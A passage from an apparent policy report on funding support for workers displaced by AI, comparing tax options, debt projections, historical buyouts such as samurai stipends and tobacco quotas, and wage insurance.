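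Counting only lost wages can also overstate how much support people need. A displaced manager with a large share portfolio might gain more from higher profits than the job had paid. Replacing every lost wage would waste some money on such people, though a cleaner with no savings would need the full amount.

### When displacement runs ahead of growth

The bills in the table fall over time because growth compounds. If full displacement took only five years, matching the no-AI income would cost 41 percent of output at 10 percent growth and 52 percent at 5 percent growth. The largest bill would come first, when society had the least extra output to pay it with and the least experience with such payments.

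Barnett and colleagues argue that if most people lost their jobs to AI, output would rise hugely, because companies can expand an AI workforce far faster than a human one. This is persuasive over a few decades, since AI that could do everyone's work could also do a great deal of extra work, and firms would have good reason to use it. The argument is less persuasive for the first few years, when factories, power plants and data centres still have to be built.

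Past automation gives some grounds for optimism, because pay can rise while the labour share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate in *Resolving the automation paradox* that this is what usually happens. They find that a somewhat lower labour share would raise average wages in the United States and eleven other rich countries. They attribute about 16 percent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

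This result doesn't hold under full displacement. In Autor and Kausik's equations, the wage is zero when the labour share is zero, so at some point further automation must start to lower pay. They also assume competitive markets. If the labour share fell because dominant companies were charging more or paying less, they would expect wages to fall too.

Compensation is also harder to fund when automation raises productivity only slightly. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that automation helps workers only if it vastly outperforms them. A machine that is barely cheaper than the person it replaces takes away a whole wage and adds almost nothing to output. Korinek and colleagues model such a case using assumptions they consider reasonable. AI takes over tasks outright, creates no new ones and raises productivity only moderately, and investment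 responds slowly. Output ends up 7.2 percent higher than without AI, but compensating the cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain. The gain would still cover the compensation, but the winners would keep so little that they might see no reason to agree to it.

The size of the transfer workers would need depends heavily on how quickly an economy can add machines and buildings. Korinek and colleagues compare two versions of their extreme scenario in which AI has the same abilities. When capital is in short supply, output is 21 percent higher than without AI, but average wages are 9 percent lower. The formula gives a required transfer of about 8 percent of output to make workers whole as a group. When investors can supply unlimited capital at the usual rate of return, average wages are 30 percent higher and workers need no transfer.

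All these sums depend on growth rates that no large rich economy has sustained and that most forecasters don't expect. According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), economists and AI experts who considered a world of extremely rapid AI progress by 2030 predicted annual growth of only 3.5 percent by 2050. At that rate, replacing all labour income would take 52 percent of output after ten years and still 39 percent after thirty. However, the same people expected 55 percent of adults to be in the labour force, so they were not forecasting full displacement. AI has also advanced quickly in 2026, so some of their predictions may be out of date. Still, many specialists doubt the 10 percent growth that would make support cheap, and people in countries without AI companies could lose their wages without getting the growth.

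### Land, energy and care

Some necessities depend on things whose supply is hard to increase, so an economy ten times as rich might not be able to give everyone ten times as much of them. The sums so far ignore this because they treat output as a single good. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) explains how these limits could push wages below the cost of staying alive.

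AI that can do any job would in effect greatly increase the supply of labour. Each extra worker adds less to output than the last when something else workers need is scarce. At first that might be physical capital such as railways and factories, which take longer to build than computing power. Better technology could offset this scarcity for many years and might even raise wages. But in the long run technology approaches physical limits, and land and energy remain scarce however much people invest.

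If only humans could do the work, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people would starve and the resulting shortage of workers would push wages back up. Wages could stay below subsistence if an AI system can do the same work for less than it costs to feed a person. People would still have a comparative advantage in the tasks where they lag AI the least, but those tasks might not pay enough to buy food. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These estimates don't cover living standards, since people could live on dividends or benefits.

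A simple version of the model in Barnett's essay shows how scarcity would affect the cost of those benefits. Output equals technology times labour, capital and land, each raised to a power, and the powers add up to one. In round numbers chosen for illustration, the powers are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour (people and AI together) and capital grow 1,000-fold while land and technology stay the same, output rises about 500-fold. Output per worker halves, and so do wages. Land still earns a tenth of all income, so the rent on each acre rises about 500-fold.

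Suppose displaced people used to spend a tenth of their income on the use of land, through housing and food, and still need as much land. Their old basket of goods now costs about 51 times as much. Buying it for all of them takes about 6 percent of output, compared with 0.1 percent if land had kept its old price. More growth of the same kind would hardly reduce that 6 percent, because land rent would rise along with output.

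So scarcity doesn't make support unaffordable in this example, but it does keep the cost from falling towards zero. Scarcity is much more dangerous for people whose payment is fixed in money or tied to the average price of everything the economy produces, because they could lose their homes even as output multiplied. A constant share of output protects against this, since it always buys the same share of the land. The example probably exaggerates the problem, because people could live in taller buildings and eat food that needs less farmland.

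Care could also stay expensive because the wages of the people who provide it rise. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, wages outside cognitive work are 34 percent higher than they would have been without AI. Those workers gain, but displaced office workers would have to pay more for anything that still needs human hands. Full displacement would remove this pressure, since human labour would be cheap and machines might do most of the caring.

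Health care costs have historically risen faster than output, as Dynan and colleagues point out, and mass job losses would also take away the insurance that many Americans get through their employers. The $15,000 floor looks cheap after a decade or two of fast growth partly because it provides only cash. A floor that also guaranteed medical treatment could cost far more, unless AI brought down the price of treatment.

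## Finding the money when wages are no longer the tax base

Governments in rich countries get much of their revenue from taxes on wages. If AI displaced most workers, that revenue would shrink just as more people needed support. Governments would then have to tax spending, profits, land or AI more.

### How much revenue depends on wages

Taxes on labour provide nearly three fifths of US federal revenue. This estimate uses figures from *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, an article by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. ITIF puts federal revenue at $4.7 trillion, the labour share at 57 percent and the average tax on labour income at 17 percent. Output was about $27.7 trillion in 2023, so labour taxes come to about $2.7 trillion.

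In the United Kingdom, income tax and National Insurance, a levy on earnings, bring in a little over two fifths of government receipts, though part of the income tax comes from pensions, rents and dividends. Value-added tax (VAT), a tax on spending, brings in about 15 percent, and corporation tax less than a tenth. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tax makes up about a third of the cost of employing someone, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026).

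Higher tax rates on the remaining wages could not fill the gap for long. Korinek and Lockwood show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that the most a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is s ÷ (1 + εs), where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output at a labour share of 60 percent. At a labour share of 20 percent it falls to 18 percent, which is less than the roughly 25 percent of output that all American taxes raise now.

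ITIF doubts that the labour tax base will erode, because displaced workers have usually found other jobs. It calculates that the labour share of income would have to fall from 57 to about 52 percent in a single year for revenue to drop below its starting level, and to about 21 percent for revenue to be below that level after ten years. The calculation leaves out the extra tax that owners would pay on their higher incomes, so it overstates the revenue lost from a given fall in the labour share.

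But ITIF's test is easy to pass because its model has output growing at about 4.5 percent a year, including inflation. If the labour share fell to 21 percent in ten years, the government would collect the same number of dollars as before, but that would be 11 percent of output instead of 17. ITIF gives good reasons not to expect a sudden fiscal collapse, though it does not show that revenue would keep up with the need for support under full displacement.

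### Taxes on consumption

Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes as the main replacement for wage taxes, as long as people still consume most of what the economy produces. A constant tax on spending does not discourage saving. With a 25 percent sales tax, $100 buys $80 worth of goods. If someone saves the $100 at 5 percent interest, they have $105 next year, which buys $84 worth, still 5 percent more. The tax does reduce what existing wealth can buy, so it reaches rich people who have no wages.

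Collecting all current American tax revenue from consumption would require a tax rate of about 37.5 percent, since consumption is about two thirds of output. If an AI investment boom cut consumption to half of output, the rate would have to be 50 percent.

Everyone who spends money pays a consumption tax, including people living on benefits. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the tax alone takes a larger share of it. They can still gain overall if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. Suppose one person spends $20,000 before tax and another spends $200,000. At a rate of 37.5 percent, they pay $7,500 and $75,000, and an equal split gives each of them $41,250.

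A consumption tax encourages people to do more for themselves at home, and they can avoid it by buying off the books or moving abroad. It would miss more if the owners of AI, or AI systems themselves, reinvested nearly everything in more computers and power plants, because little of the output would reach consumers. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing AI capital directly, and they compare the problem to deciding how much of a growing tree to harvest. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4 percent of the capital each year, which reflects how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later. Another plausible set of assumptions gives 11 percent.

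### Taxes on profits and capital

The owners of capital pay these taxes first, but other people can end up bearing them. If investors expect to keep less of their return, they may build fewer factories and data centres. Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that this lowers workers' productivity and wages. If AI displaced all workers, there would be no wages to lower, but slower growth would still leave less to share out.

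The damage comes from taxing the normal return, which is just enough to make an investment worthwhile, rather than rent. This distinction also explains much of the disagreement about whether governments undertax capital. Michel cites an estimate that equipment and software are taxed at about 5 percent and labour at about 25 percent, but considers it misleading. American companies can now deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately, which largely exempts the normal return. Profits above that level face a 21 percent corporate tax, and shareholders pay again on dividends and gains when they sell.

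Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15 percent on the extra capital income from AI. They apply 10 percent to the half that they expect to be normal returns on new investment and 28 percent to the rest, then reduce the average of 19 percent to allow for evasion. By comparison, households in the top fifth pay an average federal rate of 25.9 percent on all their income.

Owners can put off tax on rising share prices by not selling, and their heirs never pay tax on gains made before they inherit. Dynan and colleagues cite an estimate that Californian billionaires paid only about 0.2 percent of their wealth a year in individual income tax from 2023 to 2025. A wealth tax would reach gains on unsold shares, but it is unclear whether the US Constitution permits a federal one. Governments could also own shares themselves and receive part of the profits.

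### Taxes on rents

Land is the clearest source of rent. A tax on the value of unimproved land falls on landowners, discourages nothing useful, and cannot be avoided by moving the land abroad. But it is hard to separate the value of the land from the value of what people have built on it. The revenue is also limited. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so even a 100 percent tax could fund only a small part of the compensation for full displacement. Land might earn a larger share if it became scarce relative to everything else.

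AI companies could earn much larger rents from market power. One way to tax these rents is a cash-flow tax, which lets companies deduct all investment immediately, but not interest. Suppose the tax rate is 30 percent and the normal return is 5 percent. A company that invests $100 saves $30 in tax now. If the project returns $105 next year, the company then pays $31.50, which is worth $30 today, so the tax costs it nothing. If the project returns $150, the company pays $45, and the net cost in today's money is about $13, or 30 percent of the rent.

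For this to work, the government must also pay its share when projects lose money, which few governments would want to do. It is also hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. If ten companies each make a large, risky investment in AI and only one succeeds, heavily taxing its profits could discourage others from investing.

### Taxes on computing and AI use

A compute tax applies to the chips and data centres that run AI. A token tax applies to AI use, which companies measure in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *Position* (2026), which favours token taxes, rates them as easy to audit and less risky for innovation than corporate or compute taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some scholars doubt governments could define or administer robot taxes.

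The people who use AI would probably bear much of a token tax through higher prices. If businesses pay it too, the tax can accumulate along the supply chain. A parts maker that uses AI raises its prices to cover the tax, and the carmaker that buys the parts pays those higher prices plus the tax on its own AI use. Michel points out that this rewards companies for avoiding the tax rather than for producing efficiently. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax only consumers' use of AI, through VAT or a sales tax. That prevents the accumulation, but it makes the token tax a small part of a consumption tax.

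AI companies could avoid a charge per token by changing how they count tokens. Wossnig also reports an objection that token prices have been falling roughly 200-fold a year. At that pace, a fixed charge set at a tenth of this year's price would be 20 times next year's price. Charging a percentage of the price instead would solve that problem.

Michel's strongest point is that the AI tax base is too small. On an optimistic projection, AI spending would reach $1.4 trillion in 2027, and even a 100 percent tax on that would not cover the federal deficit. This rules out AI taxes as a way to fund a basic income now. The point is weaker for an economy in which AI does most of the work, since AI would then produce most of the income. But support would cost the most relative to output in the early years of displacement, when the AI tax base could still be small.

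Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to matter less as AI improves. In their framework, production needs both physical machines and the thinking that directs them. Once AI can do all the thinking and companies can copy it cheaply, machines become the scarce input and earn nearly all the income. A tax on chips, robots and other capital would then keep raising money, while a token tax would raise less and less relative to output. There may be another reason to tax AI in the shorter run. The same three economists find in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) that such a tax becomes worthwhile once office and professional workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

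Wossnig assumes nearly the opposite about where the money will be. In Wossnig's economic model, competition drives down the profits from machines, while the owner of the best AI model keeps charging far more than it costs to run. The best tax therefore depends on whether good AI models become cheap and plentiful or a few companies keep control of them. Neither paper settles this, because Growiec and colleagues don't model market power and Wossnig assumes the size of the markup.

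### When the tax base can leave

A country that taxes companies more heavily than its neighbours do may lose the ones that can easily move. So each country has a reason to keep its rates low, even if all of them would be better off with higher rates.

Benzell and Ye (2024), in *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, used a 17-region model of the world economy at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab to compare ways to fund a payment of $5,000 a year to every American adult. In the model, AI makes the American labour share fall ten times as fast as it otherwise would. When the United States alone raised its corporate tax to fund the payment, businesses left, the tax base shrank and every group was worse off despite the payment, though Benzell and Ye give no figures for this case. When a VAT or a progressive income tax funded the same payment, the poorest 76 percent were clearly better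 off, and output in 2050 was only 2 to 3 percent lower.

Those better results depend partly on people still earning wages. In the simulation, capital's share of American income reaches 60 percent by 2060, which still leaves a lot of labour income to tax. Under full displacement, the income tax would have to fall on capital too, some of which could move abroad. Minimum tax rates agreed between countries would help, but only if the countries that host AI companies adopted them.

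Countries that import AI face a different problem, because much of the profit falls outside their tax base. In Wossnig's simulation of a country like the United Kingdom, local businesses pay a foreign company a licence fee to use its AI. They deduct the fee from their taxable profits, so corporation tax collects almost nothing from it. In the simulation, about 13 percent of the country's output goes abroad every year through this fee.

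In Wossnig's model, a 15 percent tax on the income from robots inside the country raises 1.5 percent of output. A 10 percent levy on AI sales there raises 3.7 percent, because the customers cannot easily move. A 30 percent tax on AI fees leaving the country raises 4 percent, although tax treaties cap such charges. The ranking stayed the same when Wossnig varied the markup. But a real AI company might respond to a sales levy by raising its prices, and the United States has strongly opposed similar levies on its technology companies.

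### Nayebi's threshold for an AI-funded basic income

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how productive AI would have to become before the state's existing share of AI income could pay for a basic income. The measure of capability, γ, is how productive AI makes automated work compared with automation before AI. The threshold is the lowest γ at which the payment is affordable:

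**γ = [ (B/Y) ÷ ( Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1/σ) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1/σ) ) ]^σ**

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| B/Y | Basic income as a share of output, equal to $12,000 a year per adult | 0.11 |
| Θ | Public revenue share: the part of AI income that the state collects | 0.145 |
| c | Share of AI income that goes on running costs | 0.6 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily one kind of task can replace another | 0.66 |
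| A | General level of productivity | 1.08 |
| κ | Value of the capital stock, in years of output | 3.28 |

With these values, α^(1/σ) × (A × κ)^(1 − 1/σ) is 0.14, so automated capital earns 14 percent of output before AI improves it. The state collects 14.5 percent of what remains after running costs, or about 0.8 percent of output. It needs 11 percent of output, 13.5 times as much. In the model, AI income rises faster than capability, so capability has to rise only by a factor of 13.5^0.66, or about 5.6. Nayebi reports a threshold of five to six times.

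Raising the public revenue share to a third lowers the threshold to 3.2. Less competition also lowers it, because companies with market power charge more and earn larger rents for the state to share. The threshold is 5.2 with five equal AI companies and 3.4 with a monopoly. But the same basic income would buy less at a monopoly's higher prices.

The formula produces the headline result only by letting AI income grow to 1.9 times total output, which is impossible. With a public share of 14.5 percent and running costs of 60 percent, the state keeps 5.8 percent of AI income. Even if AI earned all the income in the economy, that would pay for only about half of the basic income. The monopoly result has the same flaw.

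If running costs stay at 60 percent, the public share must be at least 27.5 percent for the payment to be possible. With a public share of one third, AI would have to earn 83 percent of all income. So better AI cannot make up for a low public share, although the headline result implies that it can. The 14.5 percent is also based on the existing corporate tax rate, and governments already spend the money this tax brings in.

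### What faster growth would do to federal debt

Dynan and colleagues consider a nearer and milder future, and examine what would happen to the US budget if Congress changed nothing. They start from official projections that federal debt will rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056, then add four scenarios for AI's effects.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fewer people working | Who gets the extra income | Debt after 30 years, compared with the projection |
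|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points of GDP lower |
| 2. Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 3. Jobs lost, new ones created | 0.5 points | 2 percent | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| 4. Permanent job losses | 1 point | 6 percent | Capital owners in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt would still be higher than today in every scenario, despite these apparently large improvements. In the first scenario, only 2 of the 39 points of improvement come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Thirty come from benefits and public programmes growing more slowly than the economy, which leaves pensioners and public services behind everyone else. The other 7 come from the combined effect of higher GDP and interest rates on existing debt. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly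 illusory, since Congress might not let benefits and programmes fall behind.

Unequal gains reduce debt more than evenly shared gains because richer people pay higher tax rates. The fourth scenario has twice the extra growth of the second but the same debt, because all the new income goes to capital. If that income had gone to both labour and capital in the top fifth, debt would have been 94 points of GDP lower instead of 49. Low taxes on capital therefore added 45 points of GDP to debt over 30 years, in a scenario where most people still have jobs.

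### Signs that revenue is lagging the losses

Total revenue is a poor warning sign, because it can hold steady while workers lose a great deal. Suppose 5 percent of output moves from wages to capital. If labour is taxed at 17 percent and capital at 15 percent, the government loses 0.85 percent of output in labour tax and gains 0.75 percent in capital tax. Revenue falls by only 0.1 percent of output, but workers have lost 5 percent and the government has no extra money to compensate them. A better test is to compare the growth in revenue with the wages people have lost and the benefits they are claiming.

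Revenue from some taxes would fall sooner than from others. In the United States, payroll taxes fund most of Social Security and part of Medicare, so those programmes could run short even while total revenue held up. Taxes on profits may also bring in money late, because a company that is building data centres can deduct most of the equipment at once and pay little tax for years, even as its AI replaces workers. Its shareholders owe no tax on their gains until they sell. In countries that import AI, if licence fees paid to foreign companies rose while corporation tax receipts stayed flat, that would suggest the profits are going abroad.

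A stock market boom can hide the loss of wage taxes for a while. If AI shares soar and investors sell some of them, tax on their gains may more than replace the lost revenue, but that money could disappear when prices fall. New taxes also take time to design and pass. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, observes that major tax reforms have sometimes come well after the economic changes that made them necessary. A government that waits for revenue to fall before it starts designing new taxes could spend years without enough money to support people who have already lost their jobs.

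## Choosing between continuing payments and a buyout

Once a government has the money, it can either pay displaced people every year for as long as they need it or buy them out. In a buyout, people receive a single payment, bond or block of shares in exchange for a lost livelihood or privilege, and after that the government owes them nothing more.

The usual reason for a buyout is to overcome resistance. People whose income depends on every future budget have good reason to fight the change that displaces them, and a large sum paid up front weakens that reason. It also gives them some protection against broken promises and, unlike many benefits, doesn't shrink when they find another job.

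The choice also determines who bears which risks. With continuing payments, recipients risk a later government cutting them off, while the government risks paying for longer than planned. With a buyout, recipients bear the risk of inflation, bad investments and living longer than expected. The government risks paying for a loss that never happens, since it could hardly ask for the money back if AI displaced fewer people than forecast. It also has to fund a buyout at the start, when support costs the most relative to output.

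### Slave-owners and samurai

When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833, it granted slave-owners £20 million, equal to 40 percent of the Treasury's annual income and about 5 percent of GDP (Tax Justice Network, 2020). The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) directs the money to people "entitled to the Services of the Slaves" and allows the Treasury to borrow it. The enslaved people received nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners without pay, as "apprentices", until 1838. Compensation was based on legal title, and slave-owners also benefited from having seats and allies in Parliament.

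Britain cleared the last of the debt from this loan in 2015, long after merging the loan into other bonds. People often misunderstand this repayment. As Full Fact's *This is what we know about the government loan* explains, the date doesn't mean that the whole sum was outstanding until then. Nor were slave-owners' heirs still collecting compensation. Borrowing made the buyout much easier to bear, because growth and inflation reduced £20 million from 5 percent of output to about a thousandth of one percent by 2015.

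Japan's samurai, its hereditary warriors, also lost a privilege in the 1870s. They made up 5 or 6 percent of a population of about 30 million, according to Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished*. They lived on hereditary stipends. The government that took power in 1868 introduced conscription in 1873, so it no longer needed them to fight. Nakamura's *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)* explains that their stipends took about a third of the government's revenue.

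The buyout was voluntary at first. From December 1873, the government let samurai with small stipends exchange them for six years' worth, half in cash and half in bonds. It soon extended the offer to the rest, and about 95,000 accepted. Many were poor and immediately spent the money on living costs, and most of them were soon in difficulty. The government stopped the exchanges in July 1875, then introduced a compulsory version in August 1876. This replaced the remaining stipends of 313,517 people with bonds worth ¥174.6 million, nearly three times the government's annual budget.

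The terms nominally favoured the lower ranks. People with small stipends received bonds worth up to 14 years' income at 7 percent interest, so the yearly interest could be as much as 98 percent of the old stipend. But earlier cuts had already greatly reduced the stipends. The average low-ranking samurai received ¥415 in bonds, which paid about 8 sen a day (a yen is 100 sen) when a labourer earned 24. The 519 people at the top, mostly former lords, received 18 percent of the total.

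Discontented samurai rebelled in 1877, and the government printed money to help pay for defeating them. Prices rose, and because the bonds paid a fixed number of yen, the interest and principal bought less. If prices rise by half, ¥29 a year buys only what ¥19 did before. The market price of the bonds also fell, which hurt anyone who had to sell. Nakamura concludes that almost all samurai became needy, while some of the former lords pooled their bonds in a bank that paid dividends of 10 to 12 percent a year.

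### Tobacco quotas and German coal

From 1938, most American tobacco growers needed a quota, a right to sell a set amount of leaf at a supported price. Owners who gave up farming could keep their quota and rent it out. By 2004 cheaper foreign leaf was undercutting the system, and Congress abolished it. Owners received $7 for each pound of quota they held, and growers received $3 for each pound they grew, in ten equal yearly instalments (Womach, 2005, *Tobacco Quota Buyout*). The buyout cost about $9.6 billion. A levy on tobacco companies of roughly 5 cents a pack paid for it, and smokers probably bore most of that through higher prices.

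Under this formula, a farmer who owned and grew 10,000 pounds of quota received $100,000 over ten years. If the farmer rented that quota instead, the landlord received $70,000 and the farmer $30,000. Hired field hands received nothing. Womach counts about 57,000 growers and 359,000 owners who grew no tobacco, so most of the money again went to quota owners. Powerful allies also helped the campaign for the buyout, which gained momentum when anti-smoking groups and the cigarette maker Philip Morris joined it in the hope of getting federal regulation of tobacco. Congress passed the buyout without that regulation.

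*The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) reports that the number of tobacco farms fell by more than half within a year of the buyout. Prices fell by about 20 percent, less than the 30 to 40 percent that Capehart (2005) had expected in *Long-Lived Tobacco Program to End*. Some growers who had rented their quota may even have gained, because they no longer paid rent. Many others were near retirement age and used the money to stop working, according to *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program* (Brown, 2013). The buyout was fairly successful, but its recipients had other crops, other jobs or a pension to turn to.

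Germany's plan to stop burning coal for electricity by 2038 combines a buyout of companies with continuing payments to workers. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG* puts the planned compensation for the two main operators, RWE and LEAG, at €4.35 billion. LEAG's share covers forgone profits and closure costs, including support for its employees. The European Commission approved RWE's share of €2.6 billion in December 2023, according to DW's *EU approves Germany's payments for early coal exit* (2023). A Bundestag paper sets out ten yearly instalments.

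Eurofound explains that coal workers who lose their jobs at 58 or older can receive an allowance for up to five years, until their pension starts. Another Bundestag paper estimates that the allowance could cost about €5 billion by 2048. The largest sum, about €41 billion, is for the coal regions. But *Gutachten zu Kohlemilliarden* (2025), by the Halle economic research institute IWH, found that the government had paid out only 5.5 percent of it by the end of 2024. Most of the money approved so far is for transport and research, and it is too early to measure its effects.

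The companies received money for property they owned, and the regional money probably reflects the coal states' political weight as well as their need. The workers' allowance does not reach the people who lose the most. According to *Der Kohleausstieg lässt sich billiger organisieren als in Deutschland praktiziert* (2024), from MCC, a climate research institute in Berlin, these are middle-aged workers, who have worked their way up to high wages and would have earned them for many more years.

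### The price of buying out a workforce

To price a lost wage, work out what each future year's pay is worth today. At 5 percent interest, $60,000 due in a year is worth $57,143 now, because that sum would grow to $60,000. The same pay due in 20 years is worth only about $22,600. For n years of work at interest rate r, the total is:

**price of a buyout = yearly pay × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r**

| Years of work left, at $60,000 a year | 5% interest | 10% interest |
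|---|---|---|
| 5 | $260,000 | $227,000 |
| 20 | $748,000 | $511,000 |
| 40 | $1,030,000 | $587,000 |

A person with 20 years left would therefore need about $750,000 at 5 percent. Paying that to 160 million American workers would take roughly $120 trillion, or about four years of US output. At 10 percent, the total would still be about $82 trillion.

Even the larger figure is probably too low. Paying 160 million people $60,000 each comes to $9.6 trillion a year, but total labour income is about $18 trillion, or 60 percent of American output, so replacing all of it would cost nearly twice as much. The formula also leaves out any growth in pay. If pay had grown by 2 percent a year, the individual price at 5 percent interest would be about $880,000.

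The interest rate matters as much as the wage. Fast growth would probably raise interest rates, which would be a reason to use 10 percent. But someone who received $511,000, earned only 5 percent on it and withdrew $60,000 a year would run out of money after about 11 years.

A buyout paid before output grows is not cheap, however rich society later becomes. If output had already grown tenfold, $120 trillion in buyouts would equal less than five months of it. But even at 10 percent annual growth, that would take about 24 years, and a worker 20 years from retirement would have retired by then.

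### Instalments, bonds and shares

Paying in instalments lets a government make the later payments from a larger economy, if output grows. Paying each worker $60,000 a year for twenty years would cost 31 percent of today's output each year. If output grew 10 percent a year, the same payments would take 12 percent of output after ten years and 5 percent after twenty. Spreading the buyout over ten years, as Congress did for tobacco, would be much harder, because each worker would receive about $97,000 a year and the yearly total would be half of today's output.

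But recipients of instalments still depend on the payer. In 2013 the White House budget office decided that automatic spending cuts would reduce the last tobacco payment by up to 7.2 percent, even though the levy on companies had fully funded it. Brown reports that the decision surprised everyone involved, including the banks that had bought payments from farmers, and that congressional offices expected to reverse it.

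A government could also compensate people with bonds. Bonds worth $120 trillion would add about four years of national output to a federal debt that already equals about one year of output. Interest at 5 percent would be $6 trillion a year, more than all current federal revenue. A government that owed so much would gain a great deal from inflation, so recipients would need bonds whose payments rise with prices. Tying payments to output would also protect recipients against rising land rents, but would cost the government more in a boom.

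Shares would adjust to growth without any such formula. If AI replaced workers and made companies far more profitable, the shares would pay the most when people had lost the most. But at a 5 percent return, $120 trillion of shares would have to earn $6 trillion a year, about half of all the income American capital now earns. The government would have to buy those shares or take them from their owners. Shares in a few AI companies would also be a risky replacement for a wage, because those companies could lose out to competitors while AI went on displacing people.

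### Who would qualify, and would they keep the money?

The earlier buyouts had lists of recipients, but nobody has a list of people displaced by AI. British officials recorded slave-owners' claims in registers, some of which appear in The National Archives' *1833 abolition of slavery act and compensation claims*, and county offices kept records of tobacco quotas. Even with the quota records, Womach puts the number of quota owners at about 416,000 and Capehart at 437,000.

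It would be hard to draw up a list of people displaced by AI. An employer might blame AI for layoffs caused by falling sales, or the reverse. A translator whose rates have halved would not appear in any count of layoffs. Investigating causes case by case was slow under Trade Adjustment Assistance. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, according to Senator Banks's office (2026), Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center was still asking for standard definitions so that studies of AI's effect on jobs could be compared.

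Support could depend on conditions in the whole economy, so that nobody would have to prove that AI took a particular job. Senator Brian Schatz has planned a bill that would trigger a government-wide response if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). But unemployment can stay low while people leave the workforce, so the share of working-age people with a job would be a better trigger. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* recommends designing support that can grow with AI's effects, while improving the data.

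Buying out every current worker would avoid having to determine whose losses AI caused, but it would miss people who have not started work. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year. Paying each of them the present value of 40 years' earnings, discounted at 5 percent, would cost about $4 trillion a year. So a buyout that included young people would become a continuing payment, made to a new group each year.

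The samurai who took the early offer are the clearest example of the risk of lump sums, although they spent the money mostly on necessities. Tobacco farmers did better. Some put the money into crops or expansions that failed, but Brown thinks most people planned for the payments to end. The payments were also much smaller than a lifetime's income, averaging about $17,000 per quota owner over ten years. After an AI buyout, people would have far more money to invest, and they could not go back to work if they lost it.

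Selling early can be sensible when the price is fair. By 2012, recipients had sold about a third of the tobacco payments to financial institutions. In the early years they often got 83 percent of the remaining total, so someone due $9,000 over nine years received $7,470. Buyers accepted a return of about 4 percent, close to the government's borrowing cost, because they thought the payments were safe.

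People who sell their shares early could miss out on large gains. Suppose a displaced worker sells $100,000 of shares to cover rent, and the shares then rise tenfold. The buyer gets the $900,000 gain that was meant to support the worker. Something similar happened on a smaller scale in Japan, where samurai holdings fell from 31 percent of national bank shares in 1880 to 23 percent by 1885. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would leave people with urgent bills holding wealth they couldn't use.

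### Wage insurance and transfers between workers

As long as people can still find other jobs, wage insurance is much cheaper than a buyout. It pays some or all of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paying job. If someone goes from $60,000 to $45,000 a year, covering the whole gap for five years costs $75,000, a tenth of the $750,000 buyout.

The MCC study estimates that five years of full wage insurance for German lignite miners would cost €0.6 billion and remove nearly all their losses. The early-retirement allowance costs €1.6 billion for the same group. The €5 billion total also covers hard coal and power stations, so comparing it with the €0.6 billion would greatly exaggerate the saving.

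In the United States, Trade Adjustment Assistance included wage insurance for older workers. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and that the programme paid for itself even on conservative assumptions. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* describes a worry that such payments could lead people to accept unsuitable jobs and remain on low pay after the support ends. The higher long-run earnings suggest that this was not the usual result.

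Wage insurance gives nothing to people who can't find another job. If AI kept lowering pay in the remaining jobs, five years of support would only postpone the loss.

Jackson and Kanik propose a continuing transfer between workers. In their model, people who build AI earn more as it improves, while people whose work it can do earn less. The government taxes the first group and subsidises the second. In a simple version, the groups are the same size, only the first builds AI, and everyone starts with an income of 50. When AI becomes four times as productive, the builders earn 100 and the others 25. A 25 percent tax on the builders brings the others back to 50 and leaves the builders with 75. When AI is 16 times as productive, the builders earn 200 and the others 12.5, and a tax of about 19 percent is enough to bring the others back to 50. Equalising the two groups' incomes would take a tax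 of 37.5 percent in the first case and about 47 percent in the second.

These taxes don't reduce output because the model assumes that everyone works just as much after paying them. In reality, highly paid AI engineers might work less or move abroad. Taxing AI companies' profits would avoid that problem. But in the version of the model with a single AI company, early profits are too small to compensate the losers, so the government still has to tax workers until profits grow.

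Like wage insurance, the transfer works only if some people still earn good wages. If AI could build better AI without human help, the engineers would need support too, and the money would have to come from whoever owned the AI.

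## Whether the vote protects people whose work is not needed

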